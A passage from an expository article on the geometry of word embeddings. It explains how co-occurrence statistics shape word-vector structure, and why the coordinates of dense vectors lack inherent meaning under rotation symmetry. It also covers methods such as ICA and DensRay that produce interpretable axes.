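Plain PMI does badly because a least-squares fit uses its few dimensions to approximate the huge negative values of rare pairs. Positive PMI is nearly as good as word2vec at similarity but much worse at analogies. The word2vec run used one random pair per real pair, fewer than usual, to match the simplified model.

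Each word2vec vector is a weighted mixture of 200 components, and the leading components had recognizable topics. The words closest to the first were names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which suggests biography. The second was about government ("council", "national", "established") and the third about geography ("adjacent", "located", "built"). These are common subjects of Wikipedia articles, so another corpus would probably produce other topics. The eleventh component was about warfare, but the words closest to the hundredth were "il", "northern", "di" and "worker", which have no obvious theme.

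### Groups inside groups

Word vectors form groups at several levels. For example, "bird" is near "fish", and both belong to a larger group of animal words. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, traced this to how $M^\star$ depends on the distance between words in WordNet, a database that links words by "is a kind of" relations. On average, $M^\star$ decreases roughly exponentially with the number of links between two words. They then proved what follows when $M^\star$ depends only on that distance and the words form a regular branching tree.

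Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The leading eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The next one is positive for the plant branch and equally negative for the animal branch, or the reverse. Such a list of scores can be an eigenvector because "organism" is equally far from both branches. When the list is multiplied by the table, the two branches' contributions to the score of "organism" cancel, and the scores inside the branches remain mirror images. By the same argument, one eigenvector separates "flower" from "tree" and another separates "bird" from "fish". With the decay rate that Nava and Wyart measured, the eigenvalue is about 2.7 for the plant–animal split and 1.8 for each of the finer splits, so a model with few dimensions keeps the plant–animal split first.

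They tested this on many 15-word trees from WordNet. The leading components matched the prediction far better than they did after randomly shuffling the words, both for vectors computed from $M^\star$ and for the output table of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Individual finer splits are harder to recover because two splits with equal eigenvalues can appear in any mixture.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derived a similar result for models that predict the next word. Their theory uses a table of which words ever follow which contexts, and the model again learns the table's largest components first. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences about organisms. It separated plants from animals by the twentieth pass through the data and learned finer properties, such as "lives in water", between the fortieth and the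 two-hundredth.

Most of the components were impossible to name individually. Combining the signs of a word's scores on the top five to seven components revealed groups. One pattern of pluses and minuses picked out past-tense verbs, and others picked out proper names, months or numbers. A group is therefore a region of the space bounded across several directions, and no single direction represents it. The proofs assume at least as many dimensions as words, which practical models don't have, but the sign patterns also gave recognizable groups in the word vectors of the language model GPT-2.

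### Parallelograms

The psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that concepts are points in a space and that an analogy completes a parallelogram, as *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) recounts. To answer "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", one starts at "goat" and moves the same distance in the same direction as from "rat" to "pig". Word2vec made the idea famous because the nearest word to king − man + woman was often "queen".

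In 2015 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues explained this with a model in which a writer's topic drifts at random through a space of meanings, and the writer uses words whose vectors lie near the current topic. They assumed that the word vectors point evenly in all directions. In *Analogies Explained* (2019), Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales based their explanation on paraphrases instead. In their account, the analogy holds if "king" and "woman" together imply the same distribution of context words as "man" and "queen" together. Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, object that evenly spread vectors would give the PMI table identical eigenvalues, whereas the actual eigenvalues vary widely. They also argue that the earlier explanations, which rely on approximate equalities between ratios of probabilities, don't establish how many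 dimensions an analogy needs or which analogies a model learns first.

Their own model gives each word a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. Suppose that two words with the same royalty value meet 1.5 times as often as chance, and two with different values 0.5 times as often. For gender, let the factors be 1.3 and 0.7. "King" and "queen" then meet 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as often as chance, and "king" and "woman" 0.35 times. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the PMI table for the four words has just two eigenvectors apart from a constant one. One is the list of royalty values and the other the list of gender values. The resulting vectors are

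| | royalty | gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| queen | 0.74 | −0.56 |
| man | −0.74 | 0.56 |
| woman | −0.74 | −0.56 |

and king − man + woman is (0.74, −0.56), exactly the vector for "queen".

This model reproduces earlier observations about word vectors. Researchers had found that the top eigenvectors of the table of co-occurrence ratios separate aspects of meaning. In the model, this happens because the attribute lists have the largest eigenvalues after the constant one. Researchers had also found that analogies improve as the number of dimensions grows and then level off. In the model, an analogy starts to work once the vectors include the eigenvectors for both of its attributes, and the improvement stops after the last attribute because the PMI table contains no further information.

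Analogies work better with PMI than with the ratios themselves because the logarithm removes an extra eigenvector that the ratio table has. In the four-word example, this eigenvector encodes the product of the two attributes, with the value 0.39 for "king" and "woman" and −0.39 for "queen" and "man". In this coordinate king − man + woman is 1.16, far from the −0.39 of "queen".

Surprisingly, an analogy survives the deletion of every sentence in the corpus that contains one of its word pairs, such as "king" with "queen" or "man" with "woman". In a model with 12 attributes and all 4,096 possible words, the deletion affects only one table entry in 4,096. "King" and "queen" still differ in how often they occur near every other masculine or feminine word, so the eigenvectors barely change. On Wikipedia data with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues set the PMI of the matching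 pairs to zero, the chance level, and found little loss of accuracy on the standard 19,544-question analogy test. The model also tolerated random noise and the removal of 85% of its words.

Parallelograms in real word embeddings are only approximate. Karkada and colleagues' 2025 study found that differences such as went − going share a common part, made up mainly of a few principal components, but also contain considerable noise. As they added dimensions, the cosine between the predicted vector and the right answer fell sharply, but accuracy held up because wrong answers also moved further from the prediction. Their scoring, like the usual method, excludes the three words in the question as answers. A score of 68% therefore means that the right word is usually the nearest remaining word to the predicted vector, which is a weaker property than forming an exact parallelogram.

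### Circles and curves

Months, years and places differ by degrees. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assumed that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. Then $M^\star_{ij}=C(i-j)$ for some function $C$ that treats forward and backward intervals alike, and each row of the 12-by-12 table is the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying the table by a wave that repeats once a year gives the same wave back:

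$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}=\lambda\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\qquad \lambda=\sum_u C(u)\cos\frac{2\pi u}{12}$$

The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same $\lambda$. Together they give month $i$ the coordinates

$$\sqrt{\lambda/6}\;\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\;\sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\Big)$$

so the months lie on a circle in calendar order, 30 degrees apart. The remaining eigenvectors are waves that repeat two or more times a year. Their amplitudes are smaller if the association between months fades smoothly with the interval, and in a three-dimensional plot the twice-yearly wave bends the circle into a saddle.

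Historical years don't wrap around, so their curve is open. The slowest waves again have the largest amplitudes and give the curve its overall shape, while faster ones add ripples. This structure also explains why a linear formula can estimate the year from a vector's first few components, and why each added component makes the estimate more precise. The curve for 1700 to 2020 on Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the assumption of even spacing fails there.

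Karkada and colleagues computed their Wikipedia vectors directly from $M^\star$ instead of training them, so the match with theory confirms the symmetry of the statistics but doesn't separately test how training behaves. Gemma 2 2B was a harder test because it isn't trained to fit $M^\star$. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is May" and found that its residual stream also contained a circle of months and a rippled curve of years. The theory correctly predicted the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves, but usually not their absolute scale. They attribute the errors in scale to an assumption that $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues, when about half of them are negative.

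The two kinds of model represent "May" differently. In the Wikipedia vectors it lies off the circle, because the same string is also a common verb. Gemma's representation of "May" is also distorted when the month is the whole prompt, but with the longer prompt the distortion fades from layer to layer.

Like the analogies, the circle of months still appears when the direct evidence for it is removed. Karkada's team set every month–month entry of the table to the chance level and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears with December more than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. The 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" weren't.

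Words can lie on a circle even if the positions between them have no meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. They moved the activation for a weekday around the circle at a constant speed, early in the network. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Activations from web text ending in a weekday formed seven clusters with nothing between them. These results are compatible with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts where the seven words lie. Researchers add the curve through them.

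The result may not carry over to quantities that vary continuously in text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moving an activation along a curve of colours or temperatures smoothly changed the model's descriptions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) recovered a sphere of star positions from the residual streams of most of the large open models they tried, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees.

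### Subspaces and coordinates

The theory of $M^\star$ predicts the dot products between word vectors, and therefore their lengths, distances, angles and principal components. Each structure lies in a subspace, a flat slice through the origin. For example, a gender difference lies along one direction, and the main circle of months lies in a plane. When Karkada and colleagues combined seasons and binary attributes in one model, the two kinds of structure occupied perpendicular subspaces.

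The theory does not determine which coordinates carry a structure, because the loss depends only on dot products, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those unchanged. Suppose the months form a circle of radius $r$ in a 300-dimensional model. The circle could lie entirely in coordinates 17 and 204, with the other 298 constant over the year, or it could be spread evenly over all 300. Each coordinate would then rise and fall once a year, reaching about $0.08r$ above and below its mean. The distances between months would be the same in both models, and the theory predicts both equally well.

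## Why the coordinates of a dense word vector need not mean anything

Count tables leave no doubt about which coordinates carry which information, because the person who builds the table decides what each column stands for.

### Columns that stand for words

In a table of positive PMI values (PMI with every negative entry replaced by zero), each column belongs to one context word, so a large coordinate is easy to interpret. With the columns "pet", "fur", "eat" and "sauce" from the earlier example, the row for "cat" is (0.32, 0.31, 0, 0) and the row for "pizza" is (0, 0, 0.85, 1.12). The 1.12 means "pizza" occurs near "sauce" about 3.1 times as often as expected by chance.

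Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, read a full-sized table in this way. They built it from Wikipedia, with 189,533 rows and about 758,000 columns, since each context word had a separate column for each of four positions around the row's word. The row for "king" had 51,409 nonzero entries. The three largest belonged to "tut" and "jeongjo" directly after the word and "adulyadej" two places after it, all from the names of monarchs. (These names are rare, and PMI favours rare contexts.)

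Named columns also show what two words have in common. Multiplying the two words' rows entry by entry gives the largest products for the contexts that are most important for both. For "Berlin" and "Canberra" these included "embassy" and "consulate-general", and for "queen" and "king" they included "uncrowned" and "majesty". The products add up to the dot product of the rows, so each product is one named context's contribution to the similarity.

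We can't attribute the similarity of two dense vectors to particular coordinates, because each coordinate's share of the dot product depends on how the vectors are oriented relative to the axes. In the first rotation example, the products of the two points' coordinates are 12 and 12 before the turn and 0 and 24 after it, while the dot product stays 24.

The readable table was not clearly worse than word2vec at analogies. With the usual addition and subtraction, it answered 45.1% of the standard test questions correctly, compared with 62.7% for 600-dimensional word2vec vectors. With a scoring rule that multiplies and divides the cosines instead, it answered 68.2% correctly, compared with 66.7% for word2vec.

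### What compression does to the names

Long rows are inconvenient for other programs, and they also miss similarities between context words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the columns for "car" and "automobile" are as separate as any other two, so their similar meaning does not bring a word that often occurs near "car" any closer to one that often occurs near "automobile". A shorter vector can merge such columns, but the merged coordinate no longer stands for a single word.

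The standard way to shorten the rows is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which approximates a table $M$ by a product of three smaller ones:

$$M\approx X\Sigma Y^\top$$

Here $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Within each of $X$ and $Y$, the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The short word vectors are the rows of $X\Sigma = MY$, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of a word's old coordinates, with the weights in one column of $Y$.

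In the small example, two dimensions reproduce the positive PMI table exactly. "Cat" and "dog" both become (0, 0.44), and "pizza" becomes (1.41, 0). The first coordinate is 0.60 times the old "eat" value plus 0.80 times the old "sauce" value, and the second is 0.71 times "pet" plus 0.70 times "fur". We could call them the food axis and the animal axis. These names fit because the example has two topics that share no contexts. In Levy and Goldberg's table, each new coordinate would be a sum over as many as 758,000 columns, with positive and negative weights.

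SGNS never builds a word-context table during training, so its vectors' coordinates can't be traced back to named columns.

### The rotation symmetry

Put the word vectors in the rows of a table $W$ and the context vectors in the rows of a table $C$. The SGNS objective depends on these numbers only through the dot products $w\cdot c$, which are the entries of $WC^\top$. If we rotate both tables by the same matrix $U$, with $UU^\top=I$, then

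$$(WU)(CU)^\top=WUU^\top C^\top=WC^\top$$

Rotating all the word and context vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, and the value of the objective too, whatever the training text. Every rotated copy of a best solution is therefore another best solution.

Suppose that training has put the animal words and their contexts "pet" and "fur" at (1, 0), and the food words and their contexts "eat" and "sauce" at (0, 1). Turning everything by 45 degrees gives

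| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| animal words, "pet", "fur" | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| food words, "eat", "sauce" | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

An animal word still has a dot product of 1 with "pet" and 0 with "eat". But the second coordinate is now 0.71 for every word in the table, so it doesn't distinguish animals from foods, and the first coordinate distinguishes them only by its sign.

Both orientations are aligned with the axes, but in different ways. In the first, the food and animal groups lie on the axes. The turn changes the difference between the groups, food minus animal, from (−1, 1) to (−1.41, 0), so in the second orientation that difference lies on an axis.

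We have to rotate both tables together. If we rotate only the word vectors, "cat" has a dot product of 0.71 with both "pet" and "eat", so the model scores them equally. For the same reason, the cosine between the vectors for "cat" in two separately trained tables is not informative until we rotate one table to match the other.

### A larger freedom

Rotations aren't the only changes that preserve the dot products between words and contexts. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the objectives of word2vec and GloVe allow any invertible matrix $A$, as long as the context vectors get the opposite treatment:

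$$W\to WA,\qquad C\to C(A^{-1})^\top$$

In 300 dimensions, the invertible linear maps that can be applied to the word vectors have 90,000 degrees of freedom, of which rotations account for 44,850. The others stretch or shear the space, which can change the cosines between words. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the second turns (1, 1) and (1, 0) into (2, 0.5) and (2, 0), which raises their cosine from 0.71 to 0.97. If the first coordinate of every context vector is halved and the second doubled, the dot products stay the same, and so does the fit to the text.

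The choice among these solutions affects test scores. Carrington and colleagues stretched a word2vec table to best match a set of human similarity ratings, which raised the correlation from 0.700 to 0.797. They fitted the stretch to the same ratings they used for scoring, so the gain shows only how far the cosines can move without changing the objective.

Three things narrow the freedom to rotations:

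- **A single table.** When words and contexts share one table, as in the simplified model of Karkada and colleagues, $A$ has to equal $(A^{-1})^\top$, which makes it a rotation.
- **A penalty on length.** Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, note that a penalty on the squared lengths of the vectors makes the best solution unique up to a rotation.
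- **The training path.** *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) gives a conservation law for models of this type. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference $W^\top W-C^\top C$ keeps its starting value. If both tables start near zero, the difference stays near zero, and only rotations can preserve that balance.

None of the three restricts the rotations themselves.

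### Where the orientation comes from

Karkada and colleagues write of their model that "There is no privileged coordinate basis in embedding space." They group each table with all of its rotated copies into one equivalence class:

$$\mathrm{REquiv}(W)=\{\,WU : U^\top U=I\,\}$$

If the eigenvalues their model keeps are not negative, its best solutions form exactly one such class. The data determine the class, but something else must determine which member training reaches.

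Their solution for the training path shows what that is in one case. Any table of word vectors factors as $W=VSU^\top$. $V$ holds each word's score on each component, $S$ holds the size of each component, and column $k$ of $U$ is the direction in which component $k$ points. Training with very small steps follows

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\tfrac12\,(M^\star-WW^\top)\,W$$

Suppose that $V$ starts out equal to the leading eigenvectors of the target table $M^\star$, with their eigenvalues in $\Lambda$. Then $M^\star V=V\Lambda$ and $WW^\top=VS^2V^\top$, and the equation becomes

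$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\tfrac12\,V\,(\Lambda-S^2)\,S\,U^\top$$

Only the middle part changes. The components grow to their final sizes while $U(t)=U(0)$, so at the end of training each component still points in the direction it happened to have at the start.

Real training doesn't begin with the right $V$. For small random starts, the result of Karkada and colleagues is that the path matches the aligned one after the best possible rotation at each moment. This leaves the orientation open, but a more general argument covers it. Let $G$ be the table of derivatives of the loss with respect to the dot products, and let $\eta$ be the step size. One step of gradient descent changes $W$ into $W-\eta GC$. If we start from $WU$ and $CU$ instead, the dot products are the same, so $G$ is the same, and the step gives

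$$WU-\eta GCU=(W-\eta GC)\,U$$

The context table behaves in the same way. Two runs that start as rotated copies of each other and process the same text in the same order therefore remain rotated copies at every step. If the starting numbers come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in all directions, the rotated start is as likely as the original, and so is the rotated result, so the direction that represents "animal" is equally likely to point anywhere.

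The original word2vec program instead draws its starting numbers from a uniform distribution. This distribution is the same along every axis but not quite the same in every direction, so the argument holds only approximately for word2vec.

Sampling noise doesn't change this conclusion. Word2vec estimates each step from a few pairs of words, but the loss on those pairs also depends only on dot products. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves the general statement for stochastic gradient descent with a fixed sequence of batches.

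Noise can keep changing the orientation of a representation. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023), a small network reached its best solutions and then drifted among them by random rotation, with data sampling as the only source of noise. Such drift can turn a component away from its starting direction, but does not tend to align the component with the axes.

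### Choosing one orientation

Some uses of word vectors require choosing a single orientation. Yrjänäinen and colleagues wanted to measure the uncertainty in word vectors, so they drew many tables at random, with better-fitting tables more likely to appear. Reversing every sign in a table is one of the permitted rotations, so each table is as probable as its negative, and every coordinate averages zero over all tables. Coordinate 17 for "cat" therefore has no useful value until someone adds a rule for choosing the orientation. The result of such a rule is called a canonical form.

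SVD comes with a rule of this kind. It puts the component with the largest spread on the first axis, the next largest on the second, and so on. Carrington and colleagues give a full set of conditions that makes the solution unique:

1. The coordinates of the word vectors all have the same total of squares, and the columns that hold them are at right angles.
2. The columns of the context table are also at right angles.
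3. The columns of the context table run from longest to shortest.
4. The first nonzero entry in each of those columns is positive.

The third condition does not uniquely determine the axes if two columns are equally long. This happens with the circle of months, where the sine and cosine waves have the same eigenvalue. Any rotation within their plane satisfies the conditions, so which month lies nearest to an axis is arbitrary.

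Karkada and colleagues use a similar orientation when they compute vectors directly from $M^\star$, so that dropping the last columns gives the vectors of a smaller model. In this orientation, a word's largest coordinates tend to be among the first few, because the spread along axis $k$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. This pattern comes from the ordering of the axes, and a random rotation would remove it. The ordering also doesn't guarantee that each axis has a meaning, since the hundredth component of the Wikipedia vectors had no theme.

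Yrjänäinen and colleagues' remedy is to fix as many context vectors as there are dimensions. They prove that the restricted model can fit any text as well as the full one, and that no two of its tables are equivalent. The fixed vectors can have any values, provided that none is a linear combination of the others. Which words' context vectors they fixed made no difference to their results.

If the fixed context vectors are chosen to be the axes themselves, every coordinate of a dense word vector has a plain meaning. Coordinate 17, for example, is the word vector's dot product with the vector of the seventeenth fixed context word. By the formula of Levy and Goldberg, that is approximately the PMI between the two words minus $\log k$. Converting an ordinary table to this form usually requires stretching the space as well as rotating it, which changes the cosines between words.

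### What makes the axes matter

Small changes to the method can remove the symmetry. One is an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. In the two-group example, this sum for one animal vector and one food vector together is 2 before the turn and 2.83 after it, so the penalty favours the first orientation. *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking* (2018) explains that without a penalty, the best solutions form a continuous set with equal loss. A small penalty turns this set into a shallow valley with a preferred point, and gradient descent moves slowly along it. Methods that search for meaningful axes often rely on such a preference.

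The other change is to the learning rate. Plain gradient descent, which Karkada and colleagues used, applies one rate to all coordinates. Adam, the usual choice for large language models, adjusts the rate for each number separately. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the starting point changed the matrix that Adam fitted by about a third, while gradient descent gave the same matrix to within rounding error. AdaGrad, which the GloVe program uses, also adjusts rates by coordinate, so the rotation argument applies to GloVe's objective but not to its training.

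### Clusters and axes

The direction of a cluster of word vectors is the average of its members divided by the length of that average. Rotating the tables rotates this direction too, and leaves the cluster just as tight and just as far from its neighbours. Finding clusters therefore provides no evidence about the axes. For example, the classifiers that He and colleagues used to recognise word categories weight all the coordinates together. After a rotation, a classifier with its weights rotated in the same way makes exactly the same decisions.

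Under a rotation-symmetric objective and plain gradient descent, nothing makes a cluster more likely to lie on an axis than on any other line through the origin. There also aren't enough axes for all the clusters, and because axes are at right angles, two groups can each have their own only if the cosine between their directions is zero. "Bird" words and "animal" words can't, because one group contains the other and their averages point in similar directions. The contrasts in Nava and Wyart's word trees (plant against animal, bird against fish) are at right angles, so one orientation could put each contrast on its own axis. The "bird" group would then have sizeable coordinates on at least two axes, the plant-animal one and the bird-fish one.

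## Rotating or constraining word vectors so that each axis has a meaning

The training objective does not determine the orientation of a word-vector table, so anyone who wants meaningful coordinates has to choose an orientation after training or change the objective. Either way, they need a test of whether a coordinate means anything.

### Word-intrusion tests

To test whether an axis has a meaning, researchers usually take the words with the highest values on it, add an intruder that has a low value on this axis and a high value on another, and ask people to find the intruder. This is easy if the top words share a meaning, as when "bigram" appears among "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son", but otherwise people can only guess.

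Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave this test to three people, using 512-dimensional SGNS vectors from a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary proceedings. The test covered both ends of every axis, with four top words and one intruder for each end. The judges found the intruder 31% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

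Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, had too many axes to test with people, so they used a formula. For each axis they measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the intruder and the top five words, and the average distance among those five. They summed each of these over all axes and divided the first sum by the second to get a score for the table. A score of 1 means the intruder is no further from the top words than they are from one another. On 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia, the original axes scored 1.258 for skip-gram and 1.095 for GloVe. The top words on one skip-gram axis were "mining", "footballer", "population", "laps" and "settled". A few axes were readable, such as one with "score", "two", "best", "three" and "four".

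Scores slightly above chance don't show that the original axes are special. Words with similar vectors have similar values on every axis, so the top five on an arbitrary axis will often include some neighbours. Even unrelated words at the top of an axis are slightly similar because they share one large coordinate. If five words each have a cosine of 0.25 with the axis and nothing else in common, their cosines with one another are about 0.06, and an intruder with a value near zero on that axis gives a ratio of about 1.07. Scoring a randomly rotated copy of the table would have given the real baseline, but Park and colleagues didn't do this.

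### Rotations for a simple table

Psychologists have a similar problem in factor analysis, which summarises the answers to many questions by a few factors. In one questionnaire about engineering, "Thinking up potential solutions to the problem" had the coordinates (0.784, −0.392) on two factors, and "Solving engineering problems is interesting to me" had (0.660, 0.630). Neither factor had an obvious meaning. After a rotation, the coordinates were (0.861, 0.157) and (0.149, 0.901) respectively, so the first factor corresponds to problem-solving and the second to interest.

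The method looks for the rotation that gives each row, or each column, only a few large values. Park's team measured the complexity of a rotated table $\Lambda$, with entries $\lambda_{ij}$ for word $i$ and axis $j$, by

$$f(\Lambda)=(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_{j\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_j\sum_{i\neq l}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

The first sum is large when single words have several large coordinates, and the second is large when single axes have large values for many words. The constant $\kappa$ sets their relative weight. In the two-group example, with one animal vector at (1, 0) and one food vector at (0, 1), both sums are 0. After a 45-degree turn, both are 1. The SGNS objective has the same value for both orientations, but this measure is lower, and so better, for the first.

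Every rotation method with a small $\kappa$ improved the scores. The best scores were 1.596 for skip-gram and 1.289 for GloVe, compared with 1.300 and 1.102 for $\kappa=1$, which ignores the row sum. The top words on one rotated axis were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet", and on another they were "that", "which", "when", "where" and "but". The correlation with human similarity ratings stayed at 0.374 and accuracy on analogies about meaning stayed at 66.8%, because rotation doesn't change the cosines between word vectors.

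Most axes were easier to interpret at one end than at the other. When Park's team scored only the end with the larger values, the best skip-gram result rose to 2.442. Axes whose top words had large values also tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.85. A rotation had already aligned these axes with groups of words, so the result doesn't show what a large value on an original axis means.

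### Rotations from labelled words

If we have a list of words with labels, such as positive and negative, we can search for the one direction that separates them. Dufter and Schütze compared ways of doing this in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019). An earlier method, Densifier, looks for a unit vector $q$ along which words with different labels are far apart and words with the same label are close together. It trains by small steps and has to correct the rotation matrix after each one, which sometimes makes the result unstable. Dufter and Schütze squared the distances, which turns the problem into

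$$\max_{|q|=1}\;q^\top A\,q,\qquad A=\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different}}dd^\top-\alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same}}dd^\top$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the vectors of two words, and the constants $\alpha$ weight the two kinds of pair. The best $q$ is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, so this method, called DensRay, needs no training.

In the earlier SGNS example, "cat" and "dog" both have the two-dimensional vector (0.31, −1.06), and "pizza" has (−2.55, 0.97). (DensRay first scales all vectors to length 1, which we can skip here.) Because "cat" and "dog" have the same vector, $q$ points along the difference between "cat" and "pizza", which gives (0.82, −0.58). If we rotate the vectors so that $q$ becomes the first axis, "cat" moves to (0.87, −0.69) and "pizza" to (−2.64, −0.69). The first coordinate now separates animals from food, and the second is the same for all three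 words.

Densifier and DensRay ranked new words almost equally well on sentiment and concreteness word lists in several languages, with rank correlations of 0.580 and 0.581 with the correct ranking. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that also yields a single direction, did slightly better at 0.618. Dufter and Schütze used DensRay to find a gender direction and deleted that coordinate. Before the deletion, "registered nurse" had a cosine of 0.33 with "woman" and 0.12 with "man". Afterwards, the cosines with "woman" and "man" differed by no more than about 0.11 for any occupation on their list.

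These axes have clear meanings because someone supplied the labels. A different list would put a different property on the first axis, and the other 299 would stay as unreadable as before.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) needs no labels. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. Applied to word vectors, it works as follows:

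1. Subtract the average vector, so that every coordinate has a mean of zero.
2. Whiten the vectors, i.e. rotate and stretch the space until every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors so that the values on each axis are as far from a normal distribution as possible.

After step 2, the variance is the same in every direction, so variance can't help choose the axes. Step 3 relies on the fact that sums of independent quantities are closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves. Suppose a feature is 0 for 90% of words and 3.16 or −3.16 for 5% each, which gives it a variance of 1. The average fourth power of its values is 10, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. An axis that mixes two such features equally has an average of 6.5, and an axis that mixes 300 of them has 3.02. ICA looks for axes with extreme distributions because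 those are the least mixed. It fails if the vectors follow a normal distribution, since their distribution is then the same after any rotation.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to 300-dimensional SGNS vectors. Words about cars had the largest values on one of the resulting axes and Italian words on another, and "ferrari" had large values on both. They scored the axes with a distance ratio like Park's. Principal components scored 1.13, varimax (one of the factor rotations) 1.26, and ICA 1.57. Vectors that they whitened without searching for meaningful axes scored 1.04. When they kept only each word's largest coordinates and set the rest to zero, ICA vectors did best on average on analogy and similarity tests.

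They then compared seven languages, using vectors that fastText, a later relative of word2vec, had learned from separate texts for each language. They ran ICA on 50,000 words from each language separately, and used translations only afterwards, to match the axes across languages. Many axes had clear counterparts. The first five were about first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. Axes also matched between fastText and BERT, a transformer that gives each token a vector that depends on its sentence, and between fastText and five image models. Principal components matched much less well, even though the researchers paired them in the same way.

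The heatmaps that illustrate these matches show only five words per axis, so a translation test is a better measure of how far the agreement goes. For each English word, the test checks whether the nearest vector in another language belongs to its translation. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran it on the original fastText vectors, and again after rotating and stretching each language's vectors at random. The table gives averages over five languages:

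| | original vectors | after random rotation and stretching |
|---|---|---|
| any linear map, fitted to known translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| rotation, fitted to known translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| principal components | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA performs far worse than methods that learn from translations, so the axes of two languages agree only partly. But its performance barely dropped when the vectors were scrambled, because whitening undoes the stretching and the search for extreme distributions undoes the rotation. This is useful because the SGNS objective determines neither the stretching nor the rotation.

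The cloud of word vectors has a few special directions along which most words lie near zero and a small group lies far out. These small groups form spikes in the cloud, and the spikes represent similar topics in different languages. The intrusion scores suggest that the numbers word2vec stores mostly aren't measured along these directions.

Not every axis that ICA finds has a meaning. The algorithm returns as many components as the user requests, and if the data contain fewer, some will be noise. Musil and Mareček assigned each word to its strongest component. For about 70% of the components, most of the assigned words lay on one side of zero. The rest had few assigned words, which lay on both sides. Musil and Mareček suspect that the one-sided components carry the meaning. An intruder test supports this, since GPT-3.5 was better at finding the word that didn't belong on components with more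 assigned words.

In the human test, ICA raised the success rate from 31% to 42%. Musil and Mareček estimate that the maximum is about 50%, because most components have a meaning at only one end, though lucky guesses on the other ends would raise it to about 60%. In a smaller trial, GPT-4 found 51% of the intruders for ICA and 27% for the original axes.

ICA starts from random numbers, so it gives a slightly different result each time, but a large proportion of the components in one run had a single close counterpart in another. Some were very specific to the corpus, such as one that represented the surnames of famous people called David. Others combined sensibly. In vectors from fiction, the words with the highest product of the "sound" and "animals" components were "growl", "barking" and "purr".

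### Sparse and non-negative vectors

Rotation and ICA can give a 300-dimensional table at most 300 axes, and language has more than 300 topics. Other methods build meaningful axes into the objective, and can have as many as they like. In 2012, Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell proposed non-negative sparse embedding. It starts with a row of corpus statistics $x_i$ for each word and finds a new vector $a_i$ and a shared table $D$ that minimise

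$$\sum_i\Big(\|x_i-a_iD\|^2+\lambda\|a_i\|_1\Big)\qquad\text{with every entry of } a_i\ge 0$$

where $\|a_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $a_i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this sparsity penalty. The rows of $D$ can have a length of at most 1. Without that limit, the method could escape the penalty by shrinking every $a_i$ and enlarging $D$.

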